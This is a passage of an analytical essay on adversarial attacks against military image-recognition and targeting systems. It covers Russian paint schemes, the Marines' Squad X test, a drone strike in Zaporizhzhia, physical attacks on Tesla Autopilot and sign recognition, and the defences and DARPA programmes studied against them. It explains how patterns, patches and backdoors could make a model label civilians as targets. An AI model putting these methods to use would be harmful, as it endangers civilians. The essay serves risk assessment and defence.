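Civilians use many of the roads where Ukraine's drones attack trucks. RFE/RL reports that the drones have destroyed trucks on these shared roads, and France 24 describes a Hornet flying over the edges of occupied Mariupol on 8 May. The danger to civilians comes from how Ukraine might respond to the stripes, since the stripes themselves do not make a civilian lorry look military.

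Newdick suggests that drones could learn to look for the stripes, because nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. The paint would then mark the target. Marijan warns that a system trained too heavily on one pattern could raise false alarms over anything that resembles it, such as a civilian vehicle's logo or the print on a wall. De Cubber sees a related problem with broad categories, since a developer who trains a model on military buses would not want it to label school buses the same way.

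The stripes may spread beyond military vehicles. In August 2026, *Росія почала наносити на судна "безглуздий" деформуючий камуфляж*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, reported dazzle paint on a Russian dry-cargo ship in Istanbul. A lorry driver who believed that the stripes protected army trucks might copy them. An adversary who knew that Ukraine's software had been retrained to detect stripes could also paint them on civilian lorries, without needing to compute a gradient, because the model would already associate the pattern with military vehicles. There is no report of anyone doing this.

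Another change of paint may be more dangerous to civilians. Petro Andriushchenko, an adviser to the exiled mayor of Mariupol, says the Russians have begun painting military trucks orange instead of blue. He is unsure whether this is a seasonal trend, a shortage of blue paint or an attempt to confuse drones, according to TSN's Ukrainian news report *Росіяни почали фарбувати військові вантажівки в інший колір*. OBOZ.UA's *Россияне начали красить военные машины в другой цвет* reports that orange and blue are typical of road-building machinery, tankers and municipal vehicles, so the paint could help army trucks blend into city traffic.

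If that is the purpose, the orange colour is closer to ordinary disguise than to the stripes. A person can easily spot a striped truck, but an orange one might deceive the operator as well as the software. OBOZ.UA points out that operators would have to spend time checking such a truck or might let it pass. If Ukraine then trained its software to associate orange trucks with the military, real road crews would be the drivers most at risk, because they work on the same roads and cannot easily change how they look.

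### Tyres and painted aircraft

In 2023, satellite photographs showed old tyres laid across the wings and bodies of Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels, an air base that Ukrainian drones had attacked repeatedly. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) argues that the tyres were mainly meant to confuse missiles that compare their camera's view with stored pictures of the target, though some observers thought they were armour. Ukraine had recently begun using several missiles with infrared cameras.

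In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above once there are tyres on its wings. The War Zone treats her remark as confirmation, but she offered it as an example in a discussion of data and gave no test results. It supports the idea that the tactic can work on some models, but it is not a Russian explanation of the tyres or evidence that they saved a bomber. A missile that matches stored images may also use no machine learning, and the tyres would then not be an adversarial example in the sense used here.

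Moore's larger point was that users in the field need to be able to label new pictures and have the model retrained quickly. If the software takes six months to recognise planes with tyres on their wings, the enemy can put something else on the wings the next day, and the work is wasted.

At Engels, the Russians also painted outlines of bombers on the tarmac, and at a naval base they made a submarine silhouette with a fake tower. These false targets imitate the real object, so making them requires no knowledge of a particular model, and a person could mistake them for the real object too. They were on military bases, where a missile drawn to one would probably hit empty concrete. The same trick beside a housing block would be far more dangerous, but the painted outlines served Russia's interest because they drew missiles away from anything valuable.

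A warship in Kronstadt, near St Petersburg, has had windows painted on its hull so that it resembles buildings on the quay, according to Geekweek's Polish report *Domy malowane na okrętach*. Geekweek adds that there is no evidence that such camouflage fools modern recognition systems.

### Two American trials

Two failures of American recognition systems are better known than any of these. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the former US defence official Paul Scharre describes a test of a person detector that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had developed under the Squad X programme. According to Business Insider, the team spent six days with a group of Marines to improve the system. Eight Marines then placed it in the middle of a roundabout and tried to touch it undetected.

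Two Marines somersaulted towards the sensor for 300 metres, and two others approached it under a cardboard box. Another held branches from a fir tree in front of him. WashU's *The AI Battlefield* (2023), a university review of Scharre's book, says that the Marines reached the sensor undetected. According to Scharre, the system had learned to detect people walking, not people somersaulting or hiding in boxes.

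The Marines had no copy of the model and did no computation, but they had spent days watching the system at work, which an enemy might not be able to do. The model failed to recognise somersaulting people who were in plain view, whereas the box hid the person from the camera. A human guard would still have been suspicious of a moving box with laughter coming from it. Both failures were false negatives, and the test does not show whether the detector would have reported people who were not there.

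In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer, described an experimental Air Force target recognition program. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that developers first gave the program data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When they gave it data from another sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right only about 25% of the time, though its confidence was about 90%. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

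The 90% is the program's own estimate of its accuracy, not a measured accuracy that later fell. If both figures refer to the share of reports that were correct, a commander who trusted the confidence scores would expect 10 wrong reports in every 100 and get 75. Simpson's figures do not separate missed missiles from false detections, and only false detections would have sent a weapon to the wrong place.

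Air Force Times describes the 25% figure as accuracy in "real conditions", but Defense One describes a test, and the program was experimental. No adversary had interfered. A change of sensor and viewing angle was enough to cause the failure, as in the tests of infrared detectors at longer range.

### Why a confirmed case would be hard to establish

No one has confirmed an attack that used adversarial examples against civilians or friendly forces, partly because confirming one would require so much evidence. Investigators would need the image the weapon recorded, the exact version of its model, and the object or pattern suspected of causing the error. They could then rerun the model on the image with the object or pattern covered. If the label changed from "military truck" to "civilian truck", what they had covered would be a likely cause, but they would still have to show that someone had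 put it there on purpose.

An adversarial attack could have occurred in war without becoming public. The explosion may destroy both the adversarial pattern and the weapon's computer. If the side that used the weapon still has the recorded image, it may not want to publish proof that an enemy can control what its weapons attack. A backdoor would be even harder to find.

But there have also been few opportunities for such cases to arise. The Economist reported in 2026 that human operators still fly most combat drones remotely, and an operator is unlikely to mistake a striped truck for anything else. The absence of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if many weapons chose their own targets.

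### Misidentifications with other causes

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path met the system's criteria, which were broad enough to cover many different missiles. The jet did not answer the battery's electronic identification signals, most likely, the board thought, because its equipment had lost power. The battery was also still waiting for some of its communications equipment, so the crew had a poor picture of the wider airspace, and they fired because they believed a missile was heading for them.

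On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the radar without killing anyone. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later criticised the poor performance of the identification equipment, the weak exchange of information between air-defence units and the heavy reliance on automation. It did not find that Iraq had deceived the system.

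The Patriots classified objects by their movement on radar, not with a model trained on pictures. The case is still relevant to newer systems because the missile category was broad enough to include a jet, and the independent check, the jet's transponder, failed at the same time. The crew would have expected no transponder signal from a missile, so the missing signal seemed to confirm the classification.

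On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, mainly because of human error. The dead included seven children and Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. Three days after a suicide bombing at the city's airport, American forces had spent about eight hours following the white Toyota he was driving and concluded that he was preparing another attack. The US Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and blamed execution errors, confirmation bias and breakdowns in communication. Video showed a child at the site two minutes before the launch, but the people involved did not notice. Said found no violation of the law, and his public findings do not blame recognition software or enemy deception.

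Published criticism of the American and Israeli operations in Iran in 2026 concerns their speed. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says the widespread use of AI seems to have made possible a rate of American precision strikes unprecedented in modern US history. Noema's essay *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* blames the US Air Force's obsession with a high operating tempo for what it calls a "man-machine failure" and for many similar incidents. Air Force Times mentions a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, when explaining why Ukrainian drone companies leave the final decision to an operator. Haste can kill civilians even if no software mislabels them, so criticism of the pace is not evidence that a model made the error in a particular strike.

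The strike in which software most plausibly chose the final target took place in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on 6 July 2026, when a Russian Molniya drone exploded at a petrol station and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian specialists believe the drone was fully autonomous. It had a camera but no antenna for an operator's signals, and none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting.

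A drone without a radio could just be flying to a fixed point, so the computer inside is stronger evidence. The computer was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial module costing a few hundred dollars. The Russians had not encrypted it, so the specialists could examine the terrain pictures that kept the drone on course and the code that, they say, showed which kinds of object it had been trained to attack. They believe an operator chose the petrol station and the software was meant to pick out the exact target on arrival.

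According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the model had reportedly learned to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building near the petrol station and exploded before reaching the tanks. If this account is right, the developers had trained the model to find an object that petrol stations keep for civilian customers, and the deaths did not result from a wrong label. ČT24's *Ruský dron řízený AI zabil tři civilisty*, from Czech public television, reports that the drone's target list also included petrol stations.

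All of this relies on the work of Ukrainian officials and experts, who represent one side in the war. New York Times reporters photographed the modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. ČT24 quotes Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, as saying that the use of autonomous AI in the strike "would be" the first documented case of a Russian drone of this type causing civilian casualties.

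None of these accounts mentions any attempt to deceive the drone. Since the strike, however, people in Zaporizhzhia have begun to stretch plastic tarpaulins at an angle over their gas tanks, according to the Slovenian report *AI sama izbrala tarčo, trije mrtvi* (2026). These civilians hope to cause a false negative, in which the software no longer recognises the shape of the tanks.

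## What do the hypothetical cases leave out?

Predictions that adversarial examples will kill civilians rest partly on demonstrations unrelated to war. Writers on the subject have cited a school bus classified as an ostrich, a turtle classified as a rifle, and a Tesla that turned on its wipers when its windscreen was dry.

### The bus and the turtle

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, produced the ostriches by altering ordinary photographs. They chose a wrong label $l$ in advance and searched for the smallest change $r$ to a photograph $x$ that would make the network $f$ output that label:

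$$\text{minimise } \lVert r \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l$$

In the best-known set of pictures from "Intriguing properties of neural networks", the target label $l$ was always "ostrich", even for a photo of a bus. The changes averaged about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, less than two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. This is technically a targeted attack, but it changed the bus's label to something a weapon would not fire at.

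The team found such a change for every picture it tried, so it could presumably have chosen "armoured vehicle" as the wrong label if the network had included that class. But the team altered image files, and such changes usually stop working when a camera moves.

The turtle made by Athalye and colleagues solved that problem, but for a general image classifier at close range. They varied the simulated camera distance only from 2.5 to 3.0 units when designing the pattern, so the farthest view was 1.2 times as distant as the nearest. If a villager carried the turtle from 100 metres to 10 metres from a sentry gun, it would look ten times as large. With the small drone camera from the earlier examples, a 15-centimetre turtle would cover about one pixel at 100 metres. A sentry gun may have a much better lens, but its software would still have to identify the villager as holding the "rifle".

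### The Tesla's wipers

Kwik writes that threats like those in his scenarios are "not hypothetical". As evidence, he says that in a 2019 test the Chinese company Tencent made passing Teslas turn on their wipers by putting an imperceptible pattern into the broadcast on a roadside TV. His footnote cites an article from April 2017, two years before the test. A different article, MIT Technology Review's *Hackers trick Tesla's Autopilot into veering towards oncoming traffic*, does report Tencent's work.

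The researchers' own account, Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), is more modest. The car's fisheye camera feeds a network that outputs a score for rain between 0 and 1. The team first fed altered images directly into the car's software and raised the score from 0.01 to 0.82 with a change people could hardly see. It could not reproduce that change outside the software. Instead, it showed a visible, water-like texture on a TV and used the car to tune the picture. Placing a screen by the road or on the back of a taxi was only a suggestion. In a reply that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with a summary of the findings, Tesla said that the TV stood directly in front of the windscreen and called this "not a real-world situation".

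Kwik has merged the invisible digital pattern with the visible physical one and moved the screen to the roadside. The test supports part of his claim, since a physical pattern caused a false positive in a commercial product and the team did not know the network's internals. But the team could try each picture on the car. The wipers also turned on when a single score passed a threshold, without a second sensor or a person to approve the result.

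Tencent's lane test would have been better evidence. The team could hide a real lane marking only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them, but it created a false one with a few small stickers on the road at a junction, and the car steered towards the opposite lane. The researchers suspect that Tesla had trained the software on many broken and partly covered lines, which would make real lanes hard to hide. They reasoned that the same sensitivity to lane markings might make false ones easy to create. Tesla replied that a driver can override the system at any time, but a weapon with no operator would lack that safeguard.

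### Five conditions for a civilian death

An adversarial pattern can get a civilian killed only if it works on the model deployed in the field. The sensor has to capture it at a suitable range and angle, and the resulting label has to be one that permits an attack. The error then has to persist through tracking and go uncorrected by any other sensors or human review.

Commercial cars provide some of the best public evidence on these conditions, because researchers can buy the finished product. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published attacks on four car models from leading brands in the United States. They designed patterns on public models, then tested whether the patterns would hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from the cars. The patterns had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of sign, attack and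 car, and worked every time in the other two. The overall success rate was 6.7%, against an average of 51.6% in the original papers. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports consistent success against a commercial system in real driving, so some products are vulnerable, but an attacker can't tell which from laboratory results.

Even an attack that fools the detector may not change what the machine does. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, simulated a car with tracking, planning and brakes. The best attack had an average success rate of 71% against the detector alone, but the car never ran a stop sign at 25 to 35 miles per hour. The attacks were too weak at the distances that mattered, so the tracker had always picked up the sign before the car had to brake. When the researchers redesigned the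 attacks to account for the whole system, the rate at which the car ran stop signs rose by around 70 percentage points.

These two studies measured only hiding, and the odds for a false object can be very different. Wang, Xie and colleagues found that commercial cars commonly remember a sign, once detected, until they have passed it. Suppose a car has five chances to detect a sign, and a pattern fools it each time with a probability of 0.5, independently. To hide a real sign, the pattern has to work all five times. To create a false one, it has to work only once:

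$$P_{\text{hide}} = 0.5^5 \approx 3\%, \qquad P_{\text{create}} = 1 - 0.5^5 \approx 97\%$$

Tracking software can have the same bias. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) reports that at 30 frames per second, a tracker with commonly suggested settings starts to follow an object after 6 frames of detections and drops it after 60 frames without one. If the frames were independent, a pattern that worked in 63% of them, the stop-sign poster's lowest success rate, would produce six false detections in a row after about 41 frames on average, or 1.4 seconds. A hiding pattern with the same success rate would have about a one-in-a-trillion chance of working in every frame of a given run of 60.

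An attacker can also exploit the tracker. Jia and colleagues removed the detector's box around a car in street video and put a false one slightly to the side, so the tracker's path for the car went in the wrong direction. Altering three frames was enough nearly every time, while attacks that only fooled the detector succeeded at most 25% of the time. In a weapon, this could shift the point of aim even if the label stayed correct.

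Tracking may therefore be much less of an obstacle to a false target than the stop-sign simulation suggests. A false target must also receive a label that permits an attack, and the car tests don't measure how difficult that is, because a car's recognition system has no such label.

### Why the probabilities do not simply multiply

A sceptic who estimates the probability of each condition separately and multiplies the results can go wrong, as the invented figures below illustrate. In this example, one adversary in ten has a captured copy of the system on which to test patterns.

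| Condition | With a copy | Without a copy | Average adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works on the fielded model | 90% | 10% | 18% |
| Seen at the right range | 80% | 30% | 35% |
| Label permits an attack | 80% | 20% | 26% |
| Survives tracking and other sensors | 70% | 30% | 34% |
| Passes human review | 50% | 20% | 23% |
| All five | 20.2% | 0.036% | 2.0% |

Multiplying the first five averages gives about 0.13%, or 1 in 780. But the two kinds of adversary have to be calculated separately:

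$$0.1 \times 20.2\% + 0.9 \times 0.036\% \approx 2.0\%$$

That is about 1 in 49, or 16 times the sceptic's figure. The conditions share a cause, because an adversary with a copy can test the label, the range and the tracker together, as the researchers did when they redesigned the stop-sign attack. Nearly all the risk comes from the one adversary in ten who has a copy. If the weapon fires without human review, the last condition no longer applies and the figure rises to about 4.2%, or 1 in 24.

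The true figure can also be lower than the product when the same factor makes one condition easier to meet and another harder. A pattern large enough for a distant camera to detect is easier for a person to notice, so it is less likely to pass review. RAND's football-field-sized patches are an extreme case. Nobody can reliably estimate the figure for the whole chain without knowing who the adversary is and how the weapon is used.

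### Cheaper ways to deceive

Even an adversarial attack that would work may not be worth the effort. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that many of the threats in this field are contrived. In their best-known example, an attacker wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign. Designing a subtle sticker for the sign takes expertise, and the sticker may not fool the real system. Knocking the sign over requires no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Gilmer and colleagues ask whether a motivated attacker would choose an adversarial example over an attack that doesn't involve machine learning.

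Gilmer and colleagues mainly criticise papers that propose defences against tiny changes to a randomly chosen image, not all research on adversarial examples. They report finding no compelling real case in which the attacker needed a change that people cannot detect. Most of the military scenarios do not require an undetectable change either. A figurine from a market stall, for example, only has to look harmless. Gilmer and colleagues would call this a "non-suspicious" input and consider it more realistic.

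It is harder to explain why an adversary would use adversarial examples when simpler methods exist. An adversary who wants the deployer to bomb a particular building could park a real rocket launcher beside it, set up an inflatable one, or send a false report that commanders are meeting inside. Britain redirected German bombs with false reports in the Second World War. A lorry painted army green might deceive both the software and the person reviewing its output. These methods require no knowledge of the deployer's model, and they keep working when the deployer updates its software.

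An attacker might not even have to make anything. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker presents unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Users of a phone app that labels pictures as hot dogs or not did much the same for fun, apparently without special expertise. An adversary who exploited canvas covers on farm trucks, as in the earlier example, would be doing something similar.

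An adversarial pattern does have one advantage over a decoy, in that it can be harder to notice. An inflatable launcher beside a bombed building suggests that someone wanted the building bombed. With a pattern, the victims can look like civilians to everyone except the machine, and they can carry it without knowing. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may go undetected for longer. This matters most to an adversary who wants the deployer blamed for a massacre. Someone who only wants to waste the deployer's missiles would usually do better with a decoy.

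### Why low odds do not settle the matter

Secrecy partly explains the lack of public evidence. Researchers could buy the cars, although Wang, Xie and colleagues chose not to name the four models. Targeting systems aren't for sale to them, and a system's owner has the same reasons to keep tests secret as strikes. Classified tests may have found serious weaknesses or shown that the attacks rarely work, and we would expect no public results in either case.

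Most of the published failures also involve hiding objects, so the 6.7% success rate on commercial cars is weak evidence of how often a pattern could create a false military target.

A single success could also have much larger consequences than an ordinary error. If a deployer has 50 identical sentry guns, and any given pattern has a 2% chance of fooling that model, the expected number of fooled guns is one, just as it would be if each gun failed independently with a probability of 2%. But with identical guns, there is a 98% chance that the pattern fools none of them and a 2% chance that it fools all 50. Kwik notes that the US Department of Defense compares this shared weakness to a monoculture in farming. An adversary who finds a pattern that works can repeat it, and can easily see that it worked if a gun fires at the wrong person. The deployer can see this too, though, and may switch off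 the other guns before the adversary can use the pattern again.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote Gilmer and colleagues' paper, dissents along similar lines in a section of his own. He argues that an error is more dangerous if an attacker can find it easily, repeat it and use it against many models, and that the number of possible errors is usually not important for security. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that patterns designed for one digit-recognition network also fooled others, at rates from 2% to 87%. Goodfellow considers it too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is.

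Planning for an attack can therefore make sense even if it is unlikely. Suppose a hardened model causes extra harm $c$ when there is no adversary, because it makes more ordinary mistakes, and prevents harm $b$ when there is one. If an adversary is present with probability $p$, the hardened model is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{c}{b + c}$$

Gilmer and colleagues reproduce a comparison of image classifiers in which the break-even point for one hardened model was 7.1%. That calculation gives every error equal weight. If each error under attack did ten times as much harm, for example because the adversary aimed it at a crowded market, the break-even point would fall to about 0.8%.

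The same formula also limits the argument for defending against attacks. A weapon's ordinary mistakes also kill civilians, and can happen every day without an adversary. If hardening a model makes those mistakes more common, a precaution against a rare attack may cause more deaths than it prevents. Another hardened model in the comparison was never the best choice, no matter how often attackers were present. A severe worst case is a good reason to test for an attack, but not to adopt every possible defence.

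### Which scenarios survive

The market scenario is most plausible in the narrow case where a short-range gun is set to fire whenever its classifier outputs "rifle", nobody has time to check the target, and the adversary has captured a gun of the same model. The same attack is much less plausible against a high-flying drone whose operator examines each target.

A large pattern on a roof or wall is easier to make work, because it stays still and the model only has to label it as some kind of target. Its main weakness is that an adversary could use ordinary decoys instead, which don't depend on the model. Getting a weapon to attack the deployer's own tanks is even less plausible if the adversary has to put a printed pattern on them.

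A backdoor makes both difficult attacks more realistic, because the adversary no longer has to guess how the fielded model will react. Few adversaries have the access and patience to plant one, but it gives more control than any decoy over when the error appears.

The least dramatic scenarios require the fewest assumptions. An adversary can look for mistakes that a system already makes, or repaint its own trucks and see what happens, as Russia appears to have done. If the deployer responds by lowering the system's threshold for identifying a target, civilian drivers are in danger.

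## Can technical defences and human review prevent such errors?

Technical defences make adversarial attacks less likely to succeed, but no published defence stops all of them. Most tests have measured only attacks that hide a target. A person who checks every target can catch many of the remaining false positives if they have enough time, a clear image and the confidence to overrule the machine.

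### Training the model on attacks

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while training it. For each training picture $x$ with label $y$, a program searches for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss $J$ the most, then adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower the loss on the altered picture:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} J(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

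Here $\Delta$ is the set of changes the developer chooses to prepare for, such as all changes of up to $\epsilon$ per pixel. An attack outside that set, such as a large patch, may still work. The search also increases the computing needed for training, to roughly eleven times as much if it takes ten gradient steps per picture. Hardened models also tend to make more ordinary mistakes, an increase represented by $c$ in the previous section's break-even formula.

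Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, tested three defences on a detector that looks for vehicles in paired visible and infrared drone images. Their attack hid vehicles from the undefended detector in 78.4% of cases. Adversarial training lowered that rate to 52.1%, while removing noise from the network's internal signals lowered it only to 73.3%, and cleaning the images beforehand only to 74.5%.

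To prevent false positives, the developer would also have to train the model on correctly labelled civilian vehicles and empty scenes that carry adversarial patterns. Otherwise the model may learn to treat the pattern itself as military, as could happen with Russia's striped trucks. Zhu and colleagues measured only hidden vehicles, so their figures don't show how well adversarial training prevents false positives.

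### Cleaning the image first

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a program that finds and removes suspicious regions of an image before it reaches the model. SAC uses a separate model trained to outline patches. Jedi looks for areas with unusually irregular detail, and NutNet looks for blocks that differ from ordinary photographs. PAD looks for regions that don't match their surroundings and blacks them out.

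Ma, Aldeen and colleagues (2025), in *DisPatch*, repaint the suspicious regions instead. Their program covers half of the image in a checkerboard pattern, and a diffusion model (a type of image generator) fills the gaps using the visible squares. A second pass does the same for the other half, so every part of the picture now has a newly generated version. For each pixel, the program compares the original colour $I_{ij}$ with the generated colour $\tilde{I}_{ij}$:

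$$D_{ij} = \lVert I_{ij} - \tilde{I}_{ij} \rVert_2$$

The generator can reproduce a road or a tree fairly closely, but it tends to replace an adversarial patch with something more ordinary, so the difference $D_{ij}$ is large there. The program sorts all pixels into two groups by this difference and replaces the group that changed more.

Ma and colleagues tested all five programs against false positives, using 873 photographs from the APRICOT collection. Each photograph shows a printed patch designed to make a detector report an object that isn't there. The attackers had full knowledge of the three detectors but had not designed the patches to get past the defences. The table shows how often the attacks still succeeded.

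| Defence | Chosen false object | Any false object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.2% | 42.4% |
| SAC | 3.0% | 41.1% |
| Jedi | 3.3% | 33.7% |
| NutNet | 3.3% | 25.0% |
| PAD | 1.7% | 33.8% |
| DisPatch | 1.3% | 24.8% |

An adversary who needs one particular label has little chance of success against the best defence. But on a military detector that has only military classes, any false object might count as a target, and one attack in four would still succeed. Defences can also create false objects. On one detector, SAC raised the rate of false objects from 31.5% to 43.7%, and two detectors reported PAD's black rectangles as objects.

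DisPatch needs a generator trained on the same kind of pictures as the detector. It takes about 0.32 seconds per image on a data-centre processor, so it can process only about three of the 30 images a camera records each second. Ma and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly for recorded video. Because it always sorts the pixels into two groups, it repaints part of an image even when there is no patch. This did little harm in everyday photographs of people. In a military system, however, a generator trained largely on armoured vehicles could make part of an unusual lorry look more military.

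*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 defences, mainly against patches that hide people. Without a defence, the detectors' average precision was 31%. NutNet raised it to 77% and took about 70 milliseconds per image, while PAD raised it to 76% but took about 30 seconds. On photographs of printed patches, PAD did worse than many of the other defences because it often misidentified people as patches and removed them from the image.

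Most defences helped little against patches that look like natural pictures. These patches were also weaker attacks. With no defence, the detectors' average precision stayed above 70%, compared with 34% to 44% for three more conspicuous types. Zheng and colleagues then designed attacks around each defence, which could substantially bypass many of them. SAC was easy to bypass. PAD was harder because its large, complex model makes it difficult for an attacker to compute a useful gradient.

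### Defences with a guarantee

Certified defences come with a mathematical proof that no pattern on a patch can defeat them under stated assumptions, which usually limit the number and size of the patches. ObjectSeeker, for example, runs the detector on many copies of the image, each with a different part covered. If one copy covers the patch but leaves enough of the object visible, the detector can find the object whatever is printed on the patch. The computation needed rises exponentially with the number of patches. In the test by Zheng and colleagues with a single patch, ObjectSeeker's average precision on one detector was 69%, compared with 87% for NutNet, which has no such proof.

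The guarantees also concern attacks that hide objects from the detector. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes DetectorGuard, a certified defence that reduces performance on clean images by less than 1%. It raises an alarm when it finds evidence of an object that the detector has not reported. A false target is the opposite case, in which the detector reports an object that is not there. Ma and colleagues left ObjectSeeker out of their false-positive tests for a similar reason.

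To guarantee against false targets, the system would need a different rule. It could accept the label "armoured carrier" only if the label stayed the same whichever patch-sized part of the vehicle the software covered. If a patterned sheet on a bus roof caused the false label, covering the sheet would restore the label "bus". This rule would not help if the adversary had painted the whole bus, and the system would probably miss more real armoured vehicles standing behind trees.

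### Several sensors

An infrared camera can show that a picture of a lorry on a wall has no warm engine, which is why RAND's researchers considered combining sensors the most promising defence. But a civilian lorry with an adversarial pattern on its roof does have a warm engine, so the infrared camera will confirm that a vehicle is there. Combining sensors then helps only if the infrared image also shows that the lorry is civilian, and at long range it may not.

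CamoShift, an attack by Zhu and colleagues, targets detectors that combine visible-light and infrared images. It designs a patch that resembles rust or dried mud, and a program trained on paired images estimates how the patch would look in infrared. CamoShift then shifts the vehicle's infrared image by at most 12 to 48 pixels, depending on the vehicle's size. The vehicle now appears in different places in the two images, and the network fails to match them. Against COMO, a detector built to correct for misaligned cameras, the full attack succeeded in 64.2% of cases, compared with 3.3% for a random patch. Without the shift, the camouflaged patch succeeded in 44.2%.

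Zhu and colleagues created the shift in software by cutting the vehicle out of the infrared image and pasting it beside its original position. They argue that this imitates what happens when two cameras with different exposure times film a moving vehicle. But a patch on the vehicle cannot produce such a shift on demand, and the patch's infrared appearance was an estimate. The results are therefore better evidence of a weakness in the networks than of an attack soldiers could carry out.

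Misaligned images would not help an adversary who wants to create a false target, because the detector needs matching evidence from both cameras. A real civilian vehicle already provides that evidence, so an adversary who starts with one only has to change its label. Zhu and colleagues did not test this kind of attack.

### Retraining after an attack

Once the deployer has seen a pattern, it can add pictures of that pattern to the training data. RAND's researchers restored most of a radar detector's performance this way. Whether retraining also protects against new patterns can depend on the defence. Zheng and colleagues retrained three patch-finding defences on a large collection of patches and tested them on a printed cloak design that was not in the collection. The detectors' average precision rose from 4% to 71% with SAC and from 52% to 73% with NAPGuard, but only from 18% to 22% with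 Adyolo.

Speed matters as well. Suppose the adversary introduces a new pattern every $T_a$ days, and the deployer needs $T_d$ days to notice it, collect pictures, retrain the model, test it and distribute it. If every new pattern works until the update arrives, the system is vulnerable for this share of the time:

$$\min\left(1, \frac{T_d}{T_a}\right)$$

If a new pattern appears every 30 days and each update takes 10 days, the system is vulnerable a third of the time. If each update takes 45 days, the system is always vulnerable. The deployer can update faster by testing less, but then an update meant to stop one false positive may cause others among ordinary civilian vehicles.

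### DARPA's two programmes

In 2019, DARPA started a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). According to DARPA (2019), existing defences protected only against specific attacks known in advance, and GARD was meant to develop defences against broad categories of attack and a theory of why models are vulnerable.

The programme's main public products are tools for testing. DARPA's *GARD* lists Armory, a virtual testbed for trying defences against attacks in set scenarios; the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library; the APRICOT photographs that Ma and colleagues used; and a set of sample defences from Google for people learning to evaluate them. Other researchers had started the toolbox before GARD, which then developed it further (DARPA, 2021). DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (March 2024)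 reported that DARPA had handed defensive tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. These tools make it easier to compare defences, but the success rates in the tests of 2025 and 2026 show that there is still no general defence.

A newer programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), studies what attacks can do to complete military systems. According to DARPA's *SABER*, nobody had practically demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings, so the risks to AI systems on the battlefield remained "largely unknown". The programme is to build a red team, a group that plays the enemy. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme with proposals due in May 2025, so it should still be running in October 2026.

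SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* reports that after four months of planning, the red team spends nine months attacking unmanned ground vehicles, then repeats the work on drones. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, says earlier research focused too much on the model. An adversary can also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors or the data links between them. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) adds that the red team must consider several sensors at once, such as the drones' ordinary and thermal cameras. The team will also receive different amounts of information about the systems, which should show how much an attacker needs to know.

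DARPA's public descriptions of SABER set out plans but no test results. The programme may also reveal little about false targets. The ground vehicles use machine learning to find their way over rough terrain, and SIGNAL Media mentions supply runs and casualty evacuation as uses for such machines. An attack that makes one stop or turn the wrong way would be a success for the red team but would not show whether a weapon can mistake a bus for an armoured carrier.

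### A person as the last check

Amoroso and colleagues argue that people can act as a fail-safe, because the small changes that make a model mistake a bus for an ostrich would never fool a human operator. David Danks makes the same point in IEEE Spectrum and recommends keeping people involved in decisions wherever possible. The argument depends on people and models making different mistakes. If a pattern deceives the model in 40% of cases and a reviewer independently misses 5% of those errors, both fail in 2% of cases.

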